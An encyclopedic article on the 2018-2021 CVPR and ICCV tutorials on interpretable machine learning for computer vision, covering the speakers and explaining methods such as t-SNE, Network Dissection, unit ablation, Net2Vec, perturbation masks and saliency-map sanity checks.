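# Tutorials on Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision at CVPR and ICCV, 2018 Onward

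## What the tutorials were, who taught them and what was published

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision* was a series of four tutorials on how to find out what image-processing neural networks have learned. Bolei Zhou, a computer-vision researcher, organised the first in 2018 with three colleagues and continued the series with changing speakers until 2021. Most of the slides and many of the recordings are still public.

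The series began because neural networks were improving faster than researchers' understanding of them. By 2018 they could recognise objects and scenes, write captions and answer questions about pictures. Researchers were getting better results by making the networks deeper, which means adding processing steps, and each added step made an answer harder to trace. On the web page for the first tutorial, CVPR's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision* (2018), the organisers wrote that people often saw such models as black boxes. They promised to define interpretability, give reasons for wanting it and review the methods. In ICCV's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision* (2019), they added a larger aim, to "build up consensus" on why researchers should interpret networks, which methods they should use and what industry might do with the results. They kept that wording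 almost unchanged in 2020 and 2021.

The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), held every year, and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), held every second year, are among the main meetings in the field. Both were growing fast. The chairs of CVPR (2018) accepted 979 papers, 25% more than the year before, from 3,359 submissions. The chairs of ICCV (2019) had planned for about 2,500 people but later expected about 7,000.

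Each conference runs tutorials and workshops alongside its main programme. Tutorials are for teaching. In its call for 2018 proposals, CVPR asked for a comprehensive overview of one topic, "educational rather than just a cursory survey of techniques", and described the usual audience as graduate students, with some researchers and practitioners. Proposers had to estimate attendance and explain how their plan related to tutorials from the previous three years. Workshops are more like small conferences. Researchers submit new papers to them, and CVPR distributes the proceedings. Zhou also helped to organise a CVPR workshop, *Explainable AI* (2019), which published papers such as Yoo, Kim and Kang's on training networks for interpretable classification. The tutorials have no proceedings, but their slides and videos remain. Their speakers taught largely from papers that had appeared elsewhere.

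### The four editions

Some of the talk titles use technical terms. t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten co-invented, is a technique for plotting points with hundreds of coordinates on a flat map so that near neighbours stay close together. A pre-image is a picture reconstructed from a network's internal numbers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is an image generator trained against a second network that distinguishes the generator's images from real ones. A circuit is a group of a network's parts that together carry out one recognisable computation. XAI stands for explainable AI.

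| Edition | Speaker | Talk | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2018, Salt Lake City, 18 June | Been Kim (Google) | Introduction to Interpretable Machine Learning | Slides, video |
| | Laurens van der Maaten (Facebook) | Dos and Don'ts of using t-SNE to Understand Vision Models | Slides, video |
| | Bolei Zhou (MIT) | On the Importance of Individual Units in Deep Networks | Slides, video |
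| | Andrea Vedaldi (Oxford) | Understanding Deep Networks using Natural Pre-images, Meaningful Perturbations, and Vector Embeddings | Slides, video |
| ICCV 2019, Seoul, 27 October | Andrea Vedaldi (Oxford) | Understanding Models via Visualization and Attribution | Slides |
| | Bolei Zhou (Chinese University of Hong Kong) | Understanding Latent Semantics in GANs | Slides |
| | Alan Yuille (Johns Hopkins) | Deep Compositional Networks | Slides |
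| | Alexander Binder (Singapore University of Technology and Design) | Explaining Deep Learning for Identifying Structures and Biases in Computer Vision | Slides |
| CVPR 2020, online, 15 June | Bolei Zhou (Chinese University of Hong Kong) | Exploring and Exploiting Interpretable Semantics in GANs | Slides, video |
| | Zeynep Akata (Tübingen) | Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games | Slides, video |
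| | Ruth Fong (Oxford) | Understanding Deep Neural Networks | Slides, video |
| | Chris Olah (OpenAI) | Introduction to Circuits in CNNs | Slides, video |
| CVPR 2021, online, live panel on 20 June | Wojciech Samek (Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute) | XXAI: eXtending XAI towards Actionable Interpretability | Slides, video |
| | Cynthia Rudin (Duke) | Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision: Clinical Decisions that are Computer-Aided, not Automated | Slides, video |
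| | Ari Morcos (Facebook) | Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research | Slides, video |
| | Bolei Zhou (Chinese University of Hong Kong) | Interpreting Deep Generative Models for Interactive AI Content Creation | Slides, video |

Twelve people gave the sixteen talks. Zhou spoke at every tutorial, Vedaldi at two and everyone else at one. The title of Zhou's first talk varies between sources. The printed programme lists it as *Revisiting the Importance of Single Units in Deep Networks*, which is close to the title of a paper he had posted in 2017.

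The 2018 tutorial took an afternoon and had four forty-minute talks. Its recording is available as separate talks and in two long parts, which a video mirror, *cvpr18*, lists at 1:30:45 and 1:43:26. The talks in Seoul were forty-five minutes long, and the series' page has their slides but no video. The third edition moved online because of the pandemic, and its lectures are also on the Chinese video site Bilibili. For 2021, the four speakers recorded their lectures and then held an hour-long live panel on Zoom. That edition's page links to all four lectures but not to any recording of the panel.

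### Organisers and audience

For the first edition, CVPR named Zhou, van der Maaten, Kim and Vedaldi as organisers, and the same four spoke. Vedaldi was also one of the conference's two tutorial chairs that year. For Seoul, ICCV listed Zhou, Akata, Vedaldi, Yuille and Trevor Darrell of Berkeley as organisers. Darrell and Akata did not speak there, while Binder spoke but was not an organiser. CVPR's *Tutorials* (2020) lists Zhou as the sole organiser. For 2021 the evidence is Zhou's CV, where he describes himself as "Organizer and Lecturer" of all four editions.

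*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for labelling what the individual parts of a network respond to, and this work was part of what Zhou went on to teach. David Bau, a colleague of Zhou's at MIT, was equal first author with Zhou but is not among the tutorials' named organisers or speakers. He also hosted the MIT seminar at which Zhou explained the method in *Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Learning in Visual Recognition*.

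After a master's degree at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Zhou moved in 2013 to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where Antonio Torralba supervised his doctorate. He lectured on interpretability at CVPR in 2017 as part of a broader tutorial on objects and scenes. He finished his thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*, in May 2018, a month before the Salt Lake City tutorial. That autumn he returned to Hong Kong as an assistant professor, and he ran the other three editions from there. In October 2021 UCLA Samueli (2021), the engineering school of the University of California, Los Angeles, announced that he was moving there. The following summer, the series was succeeded by CVPR's *Human-Centered AI for Computer Vision* (2022), in which Zhou and his fellow lecturers treated interpretability as one concern alongside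 fairness and interactivity.

Attendance is uncertain. The organisers' figure is "more than 1000", and the conference programmes were printed beforehand, so they have no headcounts to check it against. In 2019 the organisers gave this figure for the Salt Lake City tutorial alone. CVPR's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision* (2020) mentions tutorials "held at ICCV'19 and CVPR'18 where more than 1000 audience attended", which could mean either event or both together. In CVPR's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision* (2021), the phrase follows a list of three editions. The organisers probably made one estimate, for 2018, and repeated it on later pages. The estimate is plausible, since CVPR drew nearly 5,000 people in 2017 and more in 2018, so a thousand would have been at most a fifth of the conference.

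In Salt Lake City, Samek, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller taught a separate half-day tutorial, *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models in Computer Vision*. They taught it in the morning in Room 355 E-F, where Zhou and his colleagues gave theirs later that day. They planned to classify the existing methods, conceptually and mathematically, and then discuss when and why people need them. Samek joined Zhou's series three years later.

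Kim had also taught the subject before, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) warned that researchers did not agree on what interpretability was or how to measure it. They proposed a definition, described when explanations are and are not needed, and set out a scheme for evaluating methods rigorously. They covered machine learning in general, going back to classical AI systems. Kim's opening talk in 2018 gave that general introduction to vision researchers, and the other three speakers that afternoon discussed networks that process images.

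### How a network turns a photograph into an answer

Most of the talks concern the convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes an image through successive layers of learned filters. For example, a CNN might have to name the kind of place shown in a photograph of a dog on the grass outside a house. The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph contains 150,528 numbers.

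A filter in the first layer is a small block of numbers known as weights. The computer lays the block over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

$a = \max\left(0, \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$

Here the $x_i$ are the pixel values in the patch, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $a$ is the filter's activation there. The computer then shifts the block along and repeats the sum until it has covered the whole photograph. The results form a new grid, the filter's activation map, with high values where the photograph matches the filter's pattern. One first-layer filter might have high activations along the roofline of the house, and another over the green grass. Each filter is a unit (some speakers say "neuron"), and the units that process the same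 input in parallel make up a layer.

Units in the second layer do the same arithmetic on the first layer's activation maps instead of on pixels, so their patterns are combinations of edges and colours. Later layers combine these patterns into more complex ones. ResNet-152, a widely used network with 152 layers, produces 2,048 activation maps of 7 by 7 values each at the end of its filtering. Bau and colleagues matched one unit at that depth, number 1573, to dogs, and another, number 1410, to houses. For the photograph on the lawn, the dog unit's map should have high values at the positions over the dog and low ones elsewhere. The network then averages each map to a single number and computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible category. Its answer is the category with the largest sum, such as "yard".

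The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network and compares the scores with the correct label. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for a very large number of photographs. Places, a collection that Zhou helped to build for recognising scenes, holds ten million. The label for the lawn picture would be "yard", with no mention of a dog.

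"Black box" is a slightly odd name for a neural network, since anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation. But ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, and reading them would not explain how the network classifies images.

The speakers mostly pursued two questions about such a network. The first was which parts of the input mattered. For the lawn photograph, the answer "yard" might rest on the grass and the fence, or on the dog, if dogs appeared in many of the training pictures of yards. In the second case, the network would be right about this photograph but unreliable on others. Scoring the parts of an input by their contribution to the output is called attribution, and a heatmap of the scores is called a saliency map. Vedaldi and Binder both taught attribution methods.

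The other question is what the inside of the network represents. This includes whether unit 1573 stands for dogs, whether switching it off changes the network's answer, and whether single units are the right things to examine. Zhou's 2018 talk and Olah's talk on circuits were about this question. Van der Maaten's t-SNE maps address it less directly, by treating all of a layer's activations for one picture as a single point and plotting which pictures land close together. Zhou's later talks covered the same question for networks that generate images.

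Yuille in 2019 and Rudin in 2021 presented models designed from the start with reasoning that people could follow. Most of the other methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model that was not designed to be understood.

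## 2018: what single units in a network respond to

Been Kim opened the Salt Lake City tutorial by asking what interpretability is and when people need it. Kim's biography from MLconf, a machine-learning conference, lists the talk and the 2017 ICML tutorial as teaching on the same topic, and the ICML slides present the argument at length. In those slides, Kim and Doshi-Velez added "to humans" to a dictionary definition of interpretation as the process of giving explanations.

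Kim and Doshi-Velez's main example is a model from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because doctors regarded them as high-risk and treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat could have withheld the care that was saving asthmatic patients. More data would have confirmed the pattern. Kim and Doshi-Velez called this kind of problem underspecification, meaning that the computer's task leaves out something people care about. They found it in safety, debugging, science and law, and wherever a system optimises something slightly different from what its makers wanted. They saw less need for explanations when mistakes have minor consequences or when people already understand the problem well, and warned that an explanation can help people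 game a system.

They also set a modest standard for interpretability, "knowing enough for your downstream tasks", because nobody can follow every calculation in a large model. Kim illustrated this by having the ICML audience clap and stomp to follow decision trees. The trees grew until they were hard to follow, even though decision trees are supposed to be transparent.

### Drawing a layer as a flat map

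Laurens van der Maaten spoke next, on the dos and don'ts of t-SNE, a mapping technique that van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton had introduced in 2008. A researcher could use it to see how the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 organizes a few thousand photographs. Averaging each of the layer's activation maps gives 2,048 numbers per photograph, so each photograph is a point in 2,048-dimensional space. t-SNE then assigns each point a position on a two-dimensional map.

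Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure. The computer first calculates how strongly each photograph $j$ counts as a neighbour of photograph $i$:

$P_{j|i} = \dfrac{\exp\left(-\|x_j - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_k - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$

Here $x_i$ is the position of photograph $i$ in the original space, and $\sigma_i$ sets the width of its neighbourhood. The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the computer adjusts every $\sigma_i$ to match. It then combines $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ into a single affinity $P_{ij}$ for the pair.

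Next, the computer gives every photograph a starting position $y_i$ on the page and calculates affinities there too:

$Q_{ij} = \dfrac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$

It moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, $\sum P_{ij} \log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. $Q$ falls off more slowly with distance than $P$, so moderately similar photographs can spread out instead of crowding together on the page, which has much less room than the original space.

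The size of a cluster on the map can mislead. Each point has its own $\sigma_i$, small in a tight cluster and large in a loose one, so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally spread out on the map.

Distances between clusters are unreliable for a different reason. With $\sigma_i = 1$, a point at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61 before the division, a point at distance 3 has 0.011, and a point at distance 6 has about 0.00000002. The weight at distance 12 is smaller still, but the weights at 6 and 12 are both so close to zero that they barely affect the result. The map therefore contains almost no information about which of two distant clusters is farther away.

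Bergam and colleagues proved a stronger limit. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data multiplies every exponential in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The affinities and the possible maps therefore stay the same. For example, if points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both gives distances of about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters have almost vanished from the data, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture. A map with perfectly separated clusters can therefore come from data with arbitrarily weak separation, so the strength of clustering cannot always be inferred from the map.

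They built such an "impostor" for a real set of 2,638 cells, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. In another experiment, they took 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the centre, which made the clusters disappear from the map.

t-SNE is still useful despite the proof. The impostor data keep the original ranking of distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours. Other researchers had already proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters on the map. If photographs of dogs form a cluster on the map, a researcher has some reason to think that the network represents them as similar, but should not draw conclusions from the size of the gap around the cluster.

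In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such maps to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, and UMAP, a newer technique with similar weaknesses, in 31. Jeon and colleagues judged both techniques suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. Researchers often used them for the unsuitable tasks anyway, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of technique. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an online guide from 2016, used simple examples to help readers avoid common misreadings, but Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse in papers published after it. Three of the twelve practitioners they interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar technique.

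The two 2026 papers conflict on outliers. Jeon and colleagues relied on a user study in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show any point as extremely remote, and in a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest. The user study may well be right about points just outside a cluster, but the proof is the better guide for extreme cases such as fraud.

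### Giving each unit a label

Bolei Zhou's talk was about individual units, whereas a t-SNE map treats a layer as a whole. The research behind the talk began with the problem of how to tell what a unit responds to without relying on someone's impression of a few pictures. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues measured this by treating each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing in a photograph, and comparing its outlines with ones that people had drawn.

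Zhou, Bau and colleagues needed images with many labels, so they merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. It holds 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to their ICML workshop slides, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*. The concepts are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat".

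The measurement then goes as follows.

1. The computer runs every Broden image through the finished network and records the unit's activation map for each.
2. It finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. For a unit with 7 by 7 maps, that is about 15,500 positions out of 3.1 million.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels where the value reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's outline.
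4. It compares the outline with the labelled region for every concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and the label "dog" covers 1,500, with 400 pixels in common. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 400 = 2,100 pixels, so the IoU is 400/2,100, or 0.19. In practice the computer adds up the shared pixels over the whole dataset and divides by the combined pixels over the whole dataset:

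$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \dfrac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$

$M_k(x)$ is the outline of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region for concept $c$. The sums leave out images with no labels of the relevant type. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept the one with the highest score.

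This is a low cut-off, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each pass if they share 77. The dog unit in ResNet-152, number 1573, scored 0.216, and a train detector, one of the best units shown, scored 0.293. Scores are low partly because the method counts a unit as active at only 0.5% of positions, so its outline can never cover much of a large or common object. Bau and colleagues reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single count.

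They also asked people to check the labels. Each rater saw fifteen image patches that strongly activated a unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels for interpretable units in the last of the five filtering layers in AlexNet, an older network. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden had too few words for the simple patterns found there, and a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden scores badly even if its pattern is clear.

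### What the labels showed

Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last. What a network had trained on mattered too. Bau and colleagues compared networks trained on Places, the collection of scenes, with networks trained on ImageNet, 1.2 million photographs sorted by the object they show. The workshop slides by Zhou and colleagues give these counts of object detectors:

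| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

The Places networks were trained only on scene labels such as "kitchen" and "coast", with no labels for objects. Bau and colleagues suggested that object detectors emerged because scenes consist of objects. The counts for ResNet also include many units that detect the same object. Its last filtering layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's, but on Places it detected only about twice as many different objects.

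Networks trained without human labels developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors because it never received colour as input.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places and tracked how its units changed with the new task. A unit that had detected white dogs began detecting waterfalls, and two other dog units began detecting horses and cows.

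The most important experiment tested whether units are worth studying individually. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If so, the meaning would lie in the layer as a whole, and unit 1573 would have a label only because someone happened to examine it instead of a mixture.

Bau and colleagues treated the 256 units in AlexNet's last filtering layer as the axes of a 256-dimensional space and rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because later layers can undo it. The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' view implied that it would have about as many as before, for a different set of concepts. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. The extended study repeated the full rotation ten times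 on each of two networks, and the number of detectors clearly dropped in both.

Training tends to align concepts with individual units, but a network can work just as well when its units are much harder to label. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers on the original units and reached 51.9% accuracy; with rotated units they reached 51.7%. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but substantially reduced the number of detectors.

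### Whether the units matter

A unit with a high IoU for dogs is active where there are dogs, but the network may not use it to reach its answer. The direct test is ablation, which means switching the unit off and seeing what the network can no longer do.

Ari Morcos, who would speak at the 2021 tutorial, had carried out this test with three colleagues in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured each unit's class selectivity:

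$\text{selectivity} = \dfrac{\bar{x}^{k} - \bar{x}^{-k}}{\bar{x}^{k} + \bar{x}^{-k}}$

Here $\bar{x}^{k}$ is the unit's average activation for images of class $k$, and $\bar{x}^{-k}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance, since removing a highly selective unit reduced overall accuracy no more than removing a less selective one. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units could be misleading.

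Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They switched off units one at a time in AlexNet and in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, and measured the accuracy for each class. Removing AlexNet's unit 115, which responded to beds, lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In the layers they plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but removing any one of more than half the units in the last filtering layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

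These findings are consistent. Each class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the class that suffered most. The two groups agreed on the measurements but interpreted them differently. If importance means the effect on average accuracy, Morcos and colleagues were right that selective units are not especially important. Explaining why a network fails on a particular class, such as bedrooms, requires measuring the damage to individual classes.

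The worst loss among 365 classes will look large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by also removing random directions from a rotated layer and taking the worst loss in the same way. Removing real units caused larger losses. The researchers could also predict from a unit's concept scores which class its removal would hurt most, and were right 39% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

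Even so, recognizing a class rarely depends on a single unit. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Training also affects how concentrated the information is. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with half the units in its last filtering layer randomly switched off at each step, no single unit in that layer mattered as much to any class, and far fewer units had a clear label.

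In 2020, Bau and colleagues published a follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that updated the labelling method and investigated the units' causal role. The original study had measured only overlap, so the follow-up brought the two lines of work together. They had already extended the approach to image generators in GAN Dissection.

### Concepts as mixtures of units

Andrea Vedaldi's closing talk covered three techniques. The first was the natural pre-image, which *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) defines as a natural-looking image "whose representation has some notable property". In the simplest case, it is a reconstruction of a photograph from one layer's activations, and the layer has probably discarded whatever the reconstruction lacks. The second, meaningful perturbations, is an attribution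 method that became central to the later tutorials.

The third, "vector embeddings", addressed how many units a network uses for one concept, a question that ablation had left open. Ruth Fong and Vedaldi published the method, Net2Vec, at the same conference. Fong (2020) explained it with slides in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks* at the third tutorial.

Net2Vec starts from the same Broden images and the same activation maps as Network Dissection. But instead of searching for the one unit that best outlines dogs, the computer learns a weight for every unit in the layer. It first applies a threshold to each unit's activation map, then multiplies the result by the unit's weight and adds all the maps together. It adjusts the weights until the resulting outline matches the labelled dogs as closely as possible. The finished list of weights is the concept's vector:

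$w_{\text{dog}} = (w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_K)$

In Fong's example, the best single filter for dogs, number 169, gives an outline with an IoU of 0.18. A mixture of a few filters with the largest weights, for instance four, reaches 0.63, and all the filters together reach 0.77. These seem to be scores for one picture, since the slides mark scores for the whole dataset differently, so they aren't comparable with the 0.04 cut-off. More broadly, using all the filters instead of the best one improved performance two to four times in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times in networks trained without them.

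A single unit can also respond to several concepts. Unit 66 in AlexNet's last filtering layer scored about equally for sheep, horses and cows (0.21, 0.21 and 0.20), but Network Dissection would keep only the top label. Polysemantic neurons, units that respond to several quite unrelated things, came up again in Chris Olah's 2020 talk.

Because each concept is now a list of numbers, researchers can also add and subtract concepts. Fong's slides give the examples "grass + blue − green = sky", "tree − wood = plant" and "person − torso = foot", though the last is harder to make sense of.

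Net2Vec is consistent with the rotation test. Bau and colleagues had shown that a random mixture of units is usually worse than a single unit at detecting a concept, while Fong and Vedaldi showed that a carefully chosen mixture is better. Bau and colleagues had also noted that a concept often corresponds to several units together. Some of the improvement may still come from the fitting, which has hundreds of adjustable weights and can use labelled images of dogs to find information about dogs that is present in the layer but that the network never uses. To check this, researchers would have to remove the mixture and see which of the network's answers change, as in the earlier test.

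## 2019 and 2020: heatmaps, image generators and circuits

Vedaldi opened the Seoul tutorial with attribution, and Fong taught much of the same material online the following June. Both compared methods that trace a network's score back to the pixels with methods that hide part of a photograph and measure how the score changes.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The simplest way to trace a score is to take its gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the score for a class such as "black widow". The heatmap is brightest at the pixels with the largest effect. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, rated gradient heatmaps as blurry but reasonably good at picking out the right region.

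Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had used a linear model to illustrate a weakness of gradient heatmaps. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $\Phi(x) = w \cdot x + b$, its gradient is $w$ for every photograph, so photographs of a dog and a blank wall would get the same heatmap. In a real network the gradient varies with the photograph, but the heatmap may still highlight irrelevant areas.

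Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives much sharper pictures. Vedaldi warned that, as with the plain gradient, the heatmap for the most active unit looks about the same as the one for a random unit or the least active unit, so it explains little about any of them. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight and combine the activation maps of a late layer. It gives different heatmaps for a cat and a dog, but they are coarse because the activation maps are small.

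More broadly, Vedaldi complained that most of these methods are defined only by their procedure. A researcher can follow every step and still not know what a bright pixel means.

### Hiding parts of the image

Covering part of a photograph gives a result that is easier to interpret. In Fong's example, the probability of "chocolate sauce" varied between 10% and 90% as a patch covered different parts of the picture. But a researcher can try only a few patches, and the region that matters may have a different shape.

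Fong and Vedaldi had the computer search for the shape. It learns a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a value from 0 (blur completely) to 1 (leave alone):

$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \Phi(m \otimes x) + \lambda \|1 - m\|_1$

Here $m \otimes x$ is the photograph after blurring and $\Phi$ is the network's score for the class. The first term rewards a lower score, and the second penalises blurring more of the picture. The result should be the smallest region that must be blurred to stop the network from recognising the object.

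Small, unnatural patterns can change a neural network's answer without removing any evidence, and the first masks contained such patterns. The mask for a photograph of a cup had intricate swirls along the rim, and the mask for one of a pole had sharp marks in the sky but none on the pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore made the computer use coarse, smooth masks that still worked when shifted slightly.

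For the chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon, not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand did lower the score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that spoons were more common than jars in the training pictures of chocolate sauce, and the pictures they examined seemed to confirm it. Fong said in the 2020 talk that "an explanation should be falsifiable." She and Vedaldi could also test rival heatmaps by blurring. Another method had highlighted a truck's back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

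The weak point was $\lambda$, which sets how much lowering the score is worth compared with keeping the mask small. Different values give different masks, and nothing in the method says which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the area instead. They chose a fraction $a$ of the picture, say 10%, and looked for the mask of that size that keeps the score highest when everything else is blurred:

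$m_a = \arg\max_m \; \Phi(m \otimes x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{area}(m) = a$

To enforce the area, the computer lists the mask's values from smallest to largest and compares the list with a target, $r_a$, made of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

$R_a(m) = \|\text{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2$

For a picture of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the sorted values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. As it searches, the computer subtracts a large multiple of the penalty from the score, which pushes every value towards 0 or 1. Sorting discards the pixels' positions, so the penalty fixes only how many pixels to keep, and which ones depends on the score. This formula has a $\lambda$ too, but Fong and colleagues made it as large as the arithmetic allowed.

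Repeating the search with different mask sizes showed what the network needed first. A mask that kept 5% of the picture might leave only a dog's nose, an elephant's tusk or the fret board of a banjo. Larger masks added the rest of the object. The foreground was usually enough on its own, and where a photograph showed several animals, each added to the score. For one porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than the whole photograph, which Vedaldi called overdriving the network.

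These results show what is sufficient for a high score, but not that the network ignores the background in ordinary photographs. A mostly blurred photograph is also an unusual input for a network trained on sharp ones.

Fong and colleagues also tested their masks with the "pointing game", which counts how often the peak of a heatmap falls on the right object. On one standard set of photographs, the masks scored 88.0% with the network VGG16 and 88.9% with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM scored 86.6% and 90.4%. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.6%. Vedaldi noted that a miss is ambiguous, since either the heatmap or the network may have failed to find the object.

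Occlusion is a way to study CNNs, but it also causes problems for ordinary ones. In *Deep Compositional Networks*, Yuille (2019) presented networks that represent a vehicle as an arrangement of parts and can ignore hidden parts. They outperformed VGG on heavily occluded vehicles and could also locate the occluding object.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A heatmap can look convincing but depend little on the network it is meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. Been Kim, the first speaker at the 2018 tutorial, co-wrote the paper.

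In the model test, the researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change substantially. In the data test, they shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new network on them. This network can only memorise the labels, and its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

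Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In the model test, their heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. These heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without a neural network.

Other methods had mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, the method's heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the pixel values, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, had changed so much that the signed rankings no longer correlated with the originals. A researcher who looked only at pixel brightness could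 easily miss this change.

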